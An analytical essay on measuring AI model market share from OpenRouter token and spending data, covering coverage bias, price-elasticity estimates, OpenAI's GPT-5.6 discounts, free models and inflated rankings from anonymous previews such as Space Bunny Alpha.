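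If Menlo's estimates are right for the whole market, the two-model formula gives OpenRouter's relative coverage. The ratio of open-weight to closed use is 0.23 in Menlo's figures and between 2.7 and 3.5 in OpenRouter's, so customers are about 12 to 15 times as likely to route a unit of open-weight use through OpenRouter as a unit of closed use. For spending, the factor is about 8. These factors suggest that the tenfold difference in the earlier example is realistic.

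Relative coverage also seems to have changed over time, which makes the trend unreliable. A year earlier, when the open-weight share was 11 percent in Menlo's figures and 31 percent in OpenRouter's, relative coverage was only about 3.6. The ratio of open-weight to closed use then nearly doubled in Menlo's figures but rose six- to eightfold in OpenRouter's. Some of the gap may come from timing, since Menlo's figures stop in September and OpenRouter's open-weight share was still rising in November. Menlo also covers only businesses, and its measure of usage may not match a token count.

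Menlo's report puts Anthropic first with 55 percent of business spending on APIs, ahead of OpenAI with 31 percent and Google with 9 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but also in OpenRouter, so its interests do not all favour closed models. Anthropic's lead is at least consistent with OpenRouter's spending figures for programming, where Claude Opus 5.5 came first. The two sources seem to agree more about which companies earn the most money than about which process the most tokens.

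Payment records are a third source of evidence. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, publishes a monthly index of its customers' AI purchases. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. These percentages are shares of businesses, and a business can pay several companies.

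Ramp also tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which sell access to open-weight and Chinese models. Nolan reports that 6.1 percent of the businesses that bought any AI paid such a platform in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Ramp's customers, like OpenRouter's, lean towards technology companies, so the proportion among all businesses is probably lower. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, adds that the index leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending with other companies, such as American Express.

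However, a count of businesses is weak evidence of volume. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. The median business spends about $16 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent is $10,200. A few very heavy users could buy most of their tokens through routing platforms without changing the 6.1 percent much.

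Surveys reach organisations that neither Ramp nor OpenRouter can observe. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Ramp found that 55.9 percent of its businesses paid for AI in September. The McKinsey respondents came from 97 countries, and more than a third worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Respondents can also report using AI at a company that paid nothing for it. Neither figure measures which models people use.

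Other routing platforms, also called gateways, provide a closer check on OpenRouter's figures. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, a Chinese financial news site's summary of CNBC's reporting, includes figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway for software developers. Average daily tokens for Z.ai's GLM 5.2 rose about 27-fold in its first full week on Vercel, and the number of customers using it rose about 80-fold. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens also grew in May and June 2026. The Chinese models' gains are therefore unlikely to come only from something peculiar to OpenRouter, but Vercel's customers are developers too, so its figures may have much the same bias.

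The ranking was different on LaunchLemonade, a platform for AI agents in regulated industries, where Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used, although GLM 5.2 had entered the top five. Customers in banking or health care may have legal reasons to prefer established American suppliers, and they may be a small part of OpenRouter's traffic.

| Source | Population | Unit | Date | Result | Publisher's interest |
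|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Its own customers | Tokens and spending | November 2026 | Open-weight models: 73–78% of tokens, just over 25% of spending | Sells access to the models it ranks |
| Menlo Ventures | Businesses | Usage and spending | To September 2026 | Open-source models: 19% of usage, 4% of spending | Investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter |
| Kharazian | US businesses that use Ramp | Businesses that paid | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Ramp sells spending management |
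| Nolan, from Ramp | Ramp businesses that buy AI | Businesses that paid | July 2026 | Model-serving platforms: 6.1% | As above |
| Demirer and colleagues | Azure AI Foundry customers | Tokens | April–June 2025 | 100 trillion in total | Two authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon |
| Benaich, from McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Reported use | May–June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten use AI regularly | McKinsey advises companies on AI |
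| 许, from Vercel | Vercel's gateway customers | Tokens | Mid-2026 | GLM 5.2: about 27-fold growth in its first full week | Sells a rival gateway |
| 许, from LaunchLemonade | Customers in regulated industries | Rank by usage | Mid-2026 | Claude and ChatGPT lead, GLM 5.2 in the top five | Sells agents that run on these models |

### OpenRouter's part of all spending

A claim circulating online that OpenRouter accounts for about 1 percent of all spending on model use is one user's calculation, but published estimates give a similar share. Fradkin multiplied tokens by prices and found that OpenRouter's customers spent about $85,000 a day in January 2025 and over $200,000 a day in April, or about $31 million and over $73 million a year. Demirer and colleagues cite an earlier Menlo estimate that business spending on APIs rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle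 of the year. Dividing the annual January figure by the first Menlo figure and the annual April figure by the second gives about 0.9 percent both times.

Total customer spending on OpenRouter in November 2026 can be calculated from figures the platform published for other purposes. In the week of November 9, it handled 182 trillion tokens. Agentic keys accounted for about 79 percent of them, at an average price of $0.12 per million, or about $17 million. That was 54 percent of all spending, so customers spent about $32 million that week, a rate of $1.7 billion a year.

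Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on AI, so OpenRouter's share would be a little under 1 percent. That total includes $77 billion for finished applications, whose buyers are not choosing a model through an API. Without applications, OpenRouter's share is about 1.7 percent.

Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* gives a higher starting point. The research firm Sacra estimated that OpenRouter's own revenue had reached an annual rate of $140 million in July 2026. If all of that revenue came from fees of 5 to 5.5 percent, customers were spending $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year, or up to 2.8 percent of business spending outside applications. That is more than the November calculation gives, although customers were sending far more tokens by July. So either Sacra's estimate is too high or OpenRouter has other income. A reasonable range for OpenRouter's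 share of business spending is 1 to 3 percent.

Estimates from outside OpenRouter can be far off. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on November 27, OpenAI handled 4.9 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and billed $6.66 million, more than any other provider. But the total for all providers, $32 million a week, averages only about $4.6 million a day. Traffic grew later in the month, but not by enough to explain the difference. Vantage may have priced cached input at the full rate.

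OpenRouter's share of all tokens is probably larger than its share of spending, because its customers buy so many cheap tokens. Calculating its exact share of tokens would require totals from every large developer and cloud company, counted in the same way.

Revenue figures also suggest how much coverage differs between developers. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. At November's rate, OpenRouter's customers spend a little over $300 million a quarter on all closed models. Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI, it would be about 3 percent of the company's quarterly revenue.

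DeepSeek earned about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Nolan. OpenRouter's customers spend about that much on open-weight models every nine weeks. Much of that spending goes to other companies, and DeepSeek's revenue has probably grown since July. Still, OpenRouter could easily account for a tenth or more of DeepSeek's paid use, but it cannot account for that much of OpenAI's.

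### American companies and Chinese models

In July 2026, news organisations began to report how much American companies were using Chinese models. According to a CNBC report, partly reprinted by HumanProgress, Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies used through OpenRouter had exceeded 30 percent every week since February 8, with a peak of 46 percent. The share averaged 11 percent over the previous 12 months and 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025.

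Higher figures followed within weeks. Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which also cites an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of July. A July Fortune article (2026) gives 57 percent for one week that month. Webull's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* takes its figures from a post on X by The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter. It calls 58 percent a record but adds that the share had briefly reached 63 percent.

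These numbers are hard to reconcile. CNBC published its report on July 7, so a peak of 46 percent and a share of 63 percent in the first week of July can both be right only if the share jumped within a week or two or if the figures use different definitions. The 58 percent could be a record if it is an average over several weeks and the 63 percent is for a single week. Every account shows an increase, but its size depends heavily on the weeks and method chosen.

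All these figures describe US companies' traffic on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's 2025 study located customers by billing address, and if OpenRouter used the same method here, a "US company" is any business account with an American billing address. That would include two-person startups and the American offices of foreign firms. Counting tokens also gives the most weight to companies that run agents.

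One customer's decision can also change a model's share of traffic. Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. If a company with heavy traffic made the same switch through OpenRouter, Chinese models' share there would rise at once, even if every other American company kept the same supplier.

Some reports repeated the figures but changed the population they describe. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives CNBC's 30 and 46 percent as shares of OpenRouter's traffic, without limiting them to US companies. Park's article for the news site Forkast names OpenRouter in its text, but its headline gives the 46 percent as a share of all token usage by US enterprises.

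Ramp's data suggest that this larger population may be quite different from OpenRouter's users. In July, Chinese models had around 60 percent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter. That same month, the share of Ramp businesses that paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5 percent, and the share that paid OpenAI rose slightly to 39.7 percent. Kharazian concluded that the growth of open-source models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

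We can roughly correct for OpenRouter's uneven coverage using the relative coverage estimated from Menlo's figures, if that estimate applies to American companies and to Chinese models in particular. With the 2025 value of 3.6, a 60 percent share for Chinese models on OpenRouter would correspond to about 29 percent of American companies' use. With the lower of the November 2026 values, about 12, it would correspond to 11 or 12 percent. Either would still be a large increase from a few percent in early 2025.

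Companies named as adopters of Chinese models also use them for only part of their work. DoorDash's chief technology officer told Fortune that the company delegates "lower-level work" to Kimi. eWeek lists Airbnb among the adopters and cites its chief executive's earlier remark that the company relied heavily on Qwen. But Airbnb told CNBC that it relies mainly on American models and makes only limited use of Chinese ones (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

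## How prices and free access change the shares

A company that moves routine work from Claude to DeepSeek changes both models' shares on OpenRouter even if it does no more work than before. Lower prices can also lead people to use more AI in total. Suppose a model's price halves. A translation agency switches to it from a rival model and brings 10 billion tokens a month. A software firm that already uses the model has its coding agent attempt every repair twice, which adds 10 billion. A school that can now afford automatic feedback on essays adds another 10 billion. The model's monthly count rises by 30 billion tokens, but nobody can tell from the count alone how much came from each kind of customer.

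Only the school is a new user of AI. The translation agency's move shows that the model has gained a customer, but not that more people use AI. The software firm's extra tokens show neither a new customer nor more people using AI. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as whether rival models lost tokens and whether the number of customers rose.

Demirer and colleagues compared models' token use in the 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, the same month. The other leading models lost few tokens to it, and total traffic on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with its use. The extra tokens may have come from new customers or from existing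 customers sending more. The researchers could not separate the two because OpenRouter's public pages give mostly totals.

### Estimates of price elasticity

If the number of tokens used is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price and ε the price elasticity, total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the tokens and leaves spending unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut raises tokens by 41 percent and lowers spending by 29 percent. With an elasticity above 1, a price cut raises total spending. Economists associate that case with the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises after technology makes it cheaper.

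OpenRouter's 2025 study, by Aubakirova and colleagues, compared models' average cost per token with how much customers used them. According to BestHub's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The summary's title overstates the study's size tenfold. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) repeated the study's interpretation that weak price elasticity means developers of closed models "retain pricing power for mission-critical applications".

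But the comparison was between different models, not between different prices for the same model. Expensive models are usually more capable, which attracts customers and hides much of the effect of price. If a $3 model and a $0.30 model are equally popular, customers may be indifferent to price, or they may care a lot about it but think the expensive model is worth ten times as much.

Demirer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model. When one seller of a model charges less than another, the difference in their sales can't come from the model's capability. They regressed the logarithm of each seller's daily tokens on the logarithm of its price, along with its speed, its delay before responding and the longest text it accepts. All 32,539 observations were for open-weight models, because the sellers of a closed model nearly always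 charge the same price.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 without adjusting for the model, and 1.08 when they compared sellers of the same model. Their preferred estimate, which also removes lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in a model's popularity, was 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below 1. They still call the estimates "preliminary" in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper.

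This elasticity mostly measures how customers move between sellers of one model. If a company that hosts DeepSeek cuts its price and takes customers from another host, DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter doesn't change. The researchers acknowledge that some of the movement may come from OpenRouter's automatic routing rather than from customers' decisions. They expect the elasticity of total demand to be substantially smaller, which would rule out a Jevons effect in the short run. The response could be larger over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

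David Lisk tried to measure movement between models in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), a paper he wrote under supervision at New York University's business school. He used OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026, when posted prices hardly ever changed. Changes in a model's own price over time made up about 0.02 percent of all the price variation, and the rest came from differences between models. The data therefore can't show much about how customers respond to price changes.

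Lisk therefore combined each company's models into tiers (flagship, balanced and value), which gave him 20 products. A tier's average price does change, and changes over time now made up about 23 percent of the price variation. But a tier's average price can fall because customers move to a cheaper model within it. Lisk tried to correct for this by using the number and quality of competing products to predict prices. He then divided the products into open-weight and closed models and fitted a nested logit, a standard model of consumer choice that allows products in the same group to be closer substitutes than products in different groups.

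Lisk estimated an average elasticity of 0.78. The estimate depends on the size of the whole market, including use outside OpenRouter. Nobody observes that total, so he assumed it was twice the traffic in his data. When he assumed one and a half times instead, the elasticity rose to 1.10, so uncertainty about OpenRouter's coverage is enough to move the estimate from below 1 to above it.

His other main finding was much less sensitive to that assumption. A 10 percent price increase for one of the ten largest products raised the use of another product in its group by about 1.3 percent on average, but the use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1 percent. By this estimate, a discount on one closed model would mostly take tokens from other closed models. The data end in February 2026, shortly before open-weight models took most of the traffic on OpenRouter, so the separation between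 the groups may have weakened since.

### Savings that customers did not take

Demirer and colleagues based their finding that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones partly on a regression covering 152 models. They related the logarithm of each model's price to its score on an index of eight benchmarks, whether it was open-weight, how much text it could take in and a few other characteristics. When they also accounted for the model's age and developer, the coefficient for open-weight models was about −2, which means that an open-weight model cost about 87 percent less than a closed one with the same score (1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.87).

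Yet closed models processed most of OpenRouter's tokens at the time. If benchmark scores captured everything that customers wanted, customers of closed models were paying more than seven times as much as they needed to. The researchers suggest that the index may not capture real differences in what models can do, or that customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or limited customer support. Some of these doubts may have been mistaken, in which case customers missed real savings.

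Price alone doesn't easily explain the later shift to open-weight models, which were already far cheaper in late 2025, when their share was falling. OpenRouter attributes their gains in 2026 to better performance, and says that only a few developers had models suited to highly autonomous work in January and February. Low prices may have mattered mainly once these models were good enough for agents, which use so many tokens that small differences in price per token add up to large sums.

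### A discount on two OpenAI models

Closed models' prices used to be too stable to study. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, they changed in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. That stability ended in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI reduced the prices of two models on July 30, three weeks after launching them, and attributed the cuts to more efficient computing. Axios also noted pressure from cheaper Chinese models. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the family, went from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality and cost.

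OpenRouter's customers received a further 50 percent discount on Luna and the mid-sized Terra from July 27 to August 14. From July 30, they paid 90 percent less for Luna than at its launch and 60 percent less for Terra. Sol, the largest model, launched the same day as the other two but stayed at full price until August 17, so it can serve as a comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily tokens rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 1.11-fold for Sol.

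Dividing Luna's and Terra's growth by Sol's gives elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. Spending on Luna would have risen only about 1.4-fold because customers were paying a tenth of its launch price. Spending on Terra would have risen about 2.2-fold. These figures are rough because the discount was smaller for the first three days and an advertised promotion attracts attention that an ordinary price cut might not.

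Terra and Luna went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, while the share of models from other companies fell by 5.3 percentage points. OpenRouter concluded that most of the gain came from other companies. But a company can lose share without losing tokens if total traffic grows. OpenAI's tokens "nearly doubled" while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent. If "nearly doubled" means 1.9-fold growth, total traffic grew by about 9 percent and the other companies' tokens rose by about 3 percent.

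So the discount may have created entirely new use, or almost none. If the other companies' traffic would have grown by 11 percent without the discount, as Sol's did, they ended up with about 8 percent less than they would have had. That shortfall is close to the whole increase for Terra and Luna. The published shares fit either account, and deciding between them would require following individual customers.

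OpenRouter tracked the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the promotion. In the six days after the discount ended, about 32 percent of them used the models again, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. Daily tokens nevertheless rose to 1.38 times the promotion's average. OpenRouter wrote on X that this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning a few very large customers. Anyone using tokens to measure how widely the models had spread would have wrongly concluded that the number of customers was rising, when it had fallen.

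The same six days also show why comparing tokens before and after a price change doesn't give an elasticity. When the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, although it stayed below the launch price because OpenAI's own cuts remained in place. Use rose by 38 percent, so the comparison would imply that the higher price led customers to buy more.

### The 52-fold increase in paid tokens

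From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84 percent. Dividing the logarithmic change in tokens by the logarithmic fall in price gives

ln 52 / (ln 52 − ln 8.4) = 3.95 / 1.82 ≈ 2.2.

This ratio would be the price elasticity only if nothing except price had affected demand. But over the same period, agents came to send most of the tokens, and models became capable of longer tasks. If tokens would have grown by a factor of G with no change in price, the ratio equals ε + (ln G)/1.82, where ε is the true elasticity. The yearly totals therefore fit an elasticity of 1 with 8.4-fold growth in demand for other reasons as well as they fit an elasticity of 0.5 with about 21-fold growth.

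The 84 percent fall also doesn't measure the price cut that a typical customer received. YipitData, a market data company, attributes falling average prices to cuts in posted prices, more caching and greater use of cheap models. If customers split their tokens equally between a $2 model and a $0.20 model, and then send 90 percent to the cheaper one, the average price falls from $1.10 to $0.38, or by 65 percent, with no change in either price. In this case the average fell because customers switched models, so the fall can't explain why they switched.

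In 2025, by contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens, even though the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Customers moved to better models as the older ones became cheaper. According to YipitData, the average price on OpenRouter at the end of March 2026 was only about 15 percent lower than at the start of the year, so most of that year's fall came after March.

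OpenRouter also publishes a quarterly measure that it calls price elasticity. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives it as 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth through November 16. The measure can fall this much even if customers remain just as sensitive to price, because when growth has other causes, it is highest in the quarters when prices hardly move. Between October and November, paid tokens rose by 79 percent while the average price fell by 39 percent, a ratio of about 1.2 using logarithms. If the price had fallen by only 10 percent with the same growth in tokens, the ratio would have been 5.5.

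Spending did slow, however. Over the latest four weeks in the EconoTimes report, paid tokens rose by 39 percent from the previous four weeks, but spending did not rise. OpenRouter suggests that companies began to manage costs more carefully as the fashion for using as many tokens as possible faded. A shift towards cheaper models and more cached input would also allow token use to grow without an increase in spending.

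Token volume has also outpaced spending outside OpenRouter. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) uses data from Ramp's business customers, whose token use grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. The same ratio of logarithms is about 2.8. These figures imply that the average price fell by 58 percent, but Tunguz puts the fall at 43 percent, so he must measure price as something other than spending divided by tokens. A June article in Fortune (2026) calls similar figures from another index a case of the Jevons paradox. It combines a price fall of more than 90 percent since 2023 with a doubling of spending since late 2025, but these changes cover different periods, so they can't give an elasticity.

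The estimates range from 0.05 to 5.5 because they describe different responses, and averaging them would not give a better figure.

| Source | Price difference used | What the response includes | Ratio or elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Between different models | Popularity of models that also differ in quality | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Between sellers of one open-weight model | Mostly movement between sellers | 1.11 |
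| Lisk | Changes in the average price of a company's tier | Movement between tiers, companies and the rest of the market | 0.78, or 1.10 with a smaller assumed market |
| OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 discount | Temporary and permanent cuts to two models | Switching, extra use and the effect of publicity | About 1.1 (Luna) and 1.8 (Terra) |
| OpenRouter, January to November | Changes in the platform's average price | All growth in paid tokens, whatever its cause | 2.2 |
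| EconoTimes, by quarter | Changes in the platform's average price | All growth in paid tokens, whatever its cause | 5.5, 1.6 and 1.2 |
| Tunguz, from Ramp | Change in spending per token | All growth in customers' tokens, whatever its cause | 2.8 |

The discount on Luna and Terra is the most relevant evidence of how much a price cut will change a model's token share, though it covers two models for less than three weeks. It may also overstate the response outside OpenRouter. YipitData observed much faster shifts to cheap models on OpenRouter, whose users it considers likely to be price-sensitive, than among other customers. If OpenRouter users do respond more to price, a price cut raises a model's share on OpenRouter by more than its share of all use, and the platform's relative coverage of cheap models increases.

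### Free models

These elasticities cannot be used to predict what happens when a model becomes free, because in the formula above demand grows without limit as the price approaches zero. Demirer and colleagues note that sellers often restrict how many requests a customer can send to a free version or how much total traffic it will accept. Google offered a free experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with limited capacity from December 2024, two months before the official release. The token count of such a version depends partly on how much computing the company is willing to give away.

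Free access can also create use that would end if users had to pay even a small amount. A hobbyist might leave an agent running overnight to reorganise a photo collection because a failed run costs nothing. Another customer might use the same free model for a clinic's appointment system. Both are genuine use, unlike requests that someone sends only to raise a ranking, but token counts alone do not show which would continue after the free period.

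Token rankings count free and paid tokens equally, so a developer can gain share by offering its model for free, either openly or as an anonymous preview under a temporary name. Spend share and the 52-fold figure leave out free tokens. According to EconoTimes, OpenRouter's figures for paid use also exclude resellers' traffic and requests that customers pay for through their own accounts with a developer.

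Leaving out free models can also make use appear to grow when it has shrunk. Suppose customers send 10 trillion tokens a week to a free model, but only 2 trillion after its provider starts charging. Total use has fallen by 8 trillion tokens a week, but paid use has risen by 2 trillion. When a paid model becomes free, its use may multiply while its tokens drop out of the paid series.

Free models probably don't explain much of OpenRouter's overall growth in 2026. Total tokens, free and paid, grew about 46-fold from the week of December 1, 2025, to the last full week of November 2026. Paid tokens grew 52-fold in a slightly shorter period. Unless total traffic fell by more than a tenth during December, paid tokens became a larger share of the total. A free offer could still change an individual model's rank for a few weeks.

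### Whether spend share is a better measure

Price cuts tend to raise a model's share of spending less than its share of tokens. During the promotion, Luna's tokens rose nearly 14-fold, but spending on it rose only about 1.4-fold. Most of the elasticity estimates for single models and sellers are fairly close to 1, so spending should be fairly stable when a price changes.

A stable measure can still be inaccurate. Suppose 100 companies each process a billion tokens of customer complaints a month. Half use a model that costs $3 per million tokens, and half use one that costs $0.30. Both models do the same amount of work for the same number of companies, but the more expensive one accounts for 91 percent of the spending. Spend share would overstate that model's use, just as token share overstates a model's use when its agents reread their files.

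Selland (2026) found in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 percent went to models priced at $5 or more. At a price of $5, the 3.3 percent would bring in as much money as the 80 percent if the cheaper models cost about $0.20 on average.

A high price also does not mean that a task is important. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (adjusting web pages so that they rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal work. Measured by spending, a token used for search engine optimisation therefore counted almost nine times as much as one used for legal work.

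Another weakness of outside spending estimates is that they often depend on posted prices. CodeSOTA (2026), a website that tracks AI benchmarks, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first by spending in April 2026, at $25 million a month, but only about fourth by tokens, with 2.4 trillion. If both figures describe the same traffic, customers paid an average of more than $10 per million tokens. At the posted prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, about a quarter of the tokens would have had to be output. Agentic traffic is almost entirely input, much of it cached and billed at a lower price, which suggests that the spending estimate is too high.

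To compare output without the effect of price changes, economists value everything at one fixed set of prices. We can do this roughly for OpenRouter, where open-weight models accounted for about a quarter of spending in November 2026. If they cost 87 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed models, valuing their use at closed-model prices multiplies spending on them by about 8 to 10. Their share would then be 72 to 77 percent, close to their token share. The discount estimate dates from December 2025, before OpenAI's price cuts, so the multiplier may now be too large.

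The open-weight share of useful work is therefore around three-quarters if closed models' higher prices reflect no benefit to customers, and about a quarter if they fully reflect how much more useful closed models are. Lisk's finding that customers rarely moved between open and closed models suggests that they saw real differences, at least until February 2026. The true share on OpenRouter is probably between these limits, and better price data can't narrow the range without separate evidence of how well each model did the work.

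## How rankings can be inflated

A model can climb a ranking on tokens that customers would not have paid for or that nobody wanted, although estimates of useful work assume that somebody wanted the results. Manipulation means generating traffic to raise a count, as when a developer sends requests to its own model and discards the answers. Promotions such as free trials attract people who want the answers but might not pay for them. Inflation can also be accidental, as when an agent gets stuck in a loop or a new version of a model takes over the old one's traffic.

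There are well-documented cases of promotion and accidental inflation. The public figures show that manipulation is possible, but they would look much the same whether or not it had happened. The incentive is clear, because people treat the rankings as a measure of quality. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chu that one week's ranking represented an overall endorsement of Chinese models' capabilities, stability and cost-effectiveness.

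### Space Bunny Alpha

Anonymous previews, in which a model appears under a temporary name until its developer comes forward, are not new or unique to Chinese developers. Fradkin found that Optimus Alpha, which turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had substantial use in April 2025.

OpenRouter listed the model Space Bunny Alpha on September 23, 2026. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) reported that the model was free for a limited time and ranked third, having processed 13.9 trillion tokens by that Sunday. The following week it ranked first with 38.7 trillion, or 23 percent of the platform's total, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. A week later it had dropped off the list, according to 宋's *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%* (2026) in the same newspaper, which gave no cause. The eighth-place model that week processed only 5.02 trillion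 tokens, so Space Bunny had lost at least 87 percent of its weekly traffic.

Space Bunny's free preview had probably ended. EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026) reported on October 19 that it was over, but did not say when it had finished. That day the Chinese company MiniMax identified Space Bunny as an early version of its new model, M3.1 Flash. M3.1 Flash was also free at first, and processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its launch week, according to 宋 (2026), in *环比增长801%，DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量登顶全球第一*. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* reported that weekly use fell to 6.23 trillion tokens after MiniMax began charging.

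| Week ending (2026) | Platform total (trillion tokens) | Space Bunny or M3.1 Flash | Price to customers | GLM-5.3-Flash, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 27 | 146 | 13.9 (five days) | Free | 16.3 |
| October 4 | 166 | 38.7 | Free | 9.73 |
| October 11 | 172 | Under 5.02 | Free preview probably over | 12.2 |
| October 25 | 188 | 13.7 | Free | 13.2 |
| November 1 | 194 | 6.23 | Paid | Second place, over 14.9 |

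DoNews found that M3.1 Flash's token volume fell 55 percent in the first week of charging, so the model kept about 45 percent, although the summary above the article says more than half. That week's volume was 16 percent of Space Bunny's best week. The headline of 东方财富网's *环比大增690％，MiniMax模型冲进全球AI大模型周Token调用榜第八* (2026) gives a 690 percent rise for the same week. Both figures can be right if OpenRouter listed the free and paid versions separately. The paid version would then have grown from about 0.8 trillion tokens to 6.23 trillion while the free one disappeared.

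Most of Space Bunny's traffic was probably real work. When it left the list, OpenRouter's total rose by 6 trillion tokens, so the other models gained at least 39.7 trillion in a week. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone gained 15.4 trillion. If bots had produced Space Bunny's traffic only to raise its rank, the total should have dropped when they stopped. It seems more likely that customers moved their agents to other models. GLM-5.3-Flash, a similar model at a similar price, lost 40 percent of its tokens in Space Bunny's best week and regained some of them the following week.

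The anonymous listing also distorted the comparison between countries. National Business Daily reported a Chinese total of 57.46 trillion tokens for the week to October 4, which is too small to include Space Bunny, whose developer was still unconfirmed. The next week's total was 86.74 trillion, and the newspaper and Chu both reported growth of 51 percent. If Space Bunny had been counted as Chinese, the first total would have been 96.16 trillion, and the reported change would have been a fall of 10 percent.

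MiniMax used Space Bunny's token count in its publicity. 凤凰网's *全网霸屏的神秘太空兔揭晓，来自MiniMax新模型* (2026) repeats the company's statement that the model had processed more than 200 trillion tokens anonymously. OpenRouter's weekly figures account for roughly 60 trillion at most. Much of the rest probably came through OpenCode, a coding agent with its own model service, which recorded 6.8 trillion tokens for Space Bunny on September 24 alone. 刘's *MiniMax即将发布新模型M3.1 Flash，官方认领Space Bunny* (2026) reports that the model led the daily rankings on both platforms within three days.

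### Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha had followed the same pattern a month earlier. It appeared on OpenRouter in August, free, from an unnamed provider. According to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*, OpenCode promised a week of nearly unlimited free use and said the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. That was several times OpenRouter's daily total for all models at the time. Nolan reported that within about a week, Z.ai confirmed it had built the model, renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash and announced prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

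GLM-5.3-Flash held its position much better than M3.1 Flash once customers had to pay. According to National Business Daily, it processed 11.9 trillion tokens in the week to September 13, only 4 percent less than the week before. It was still second at the start of November. But its retention rate can't be calculated without a token total for the free week. DoNews also cautions that a high rank months later doesn't show how much of the demand came from the anonymous period. Developers who had never tried Ox Alpha could have chosen GLM-5.3-Flash for its price.

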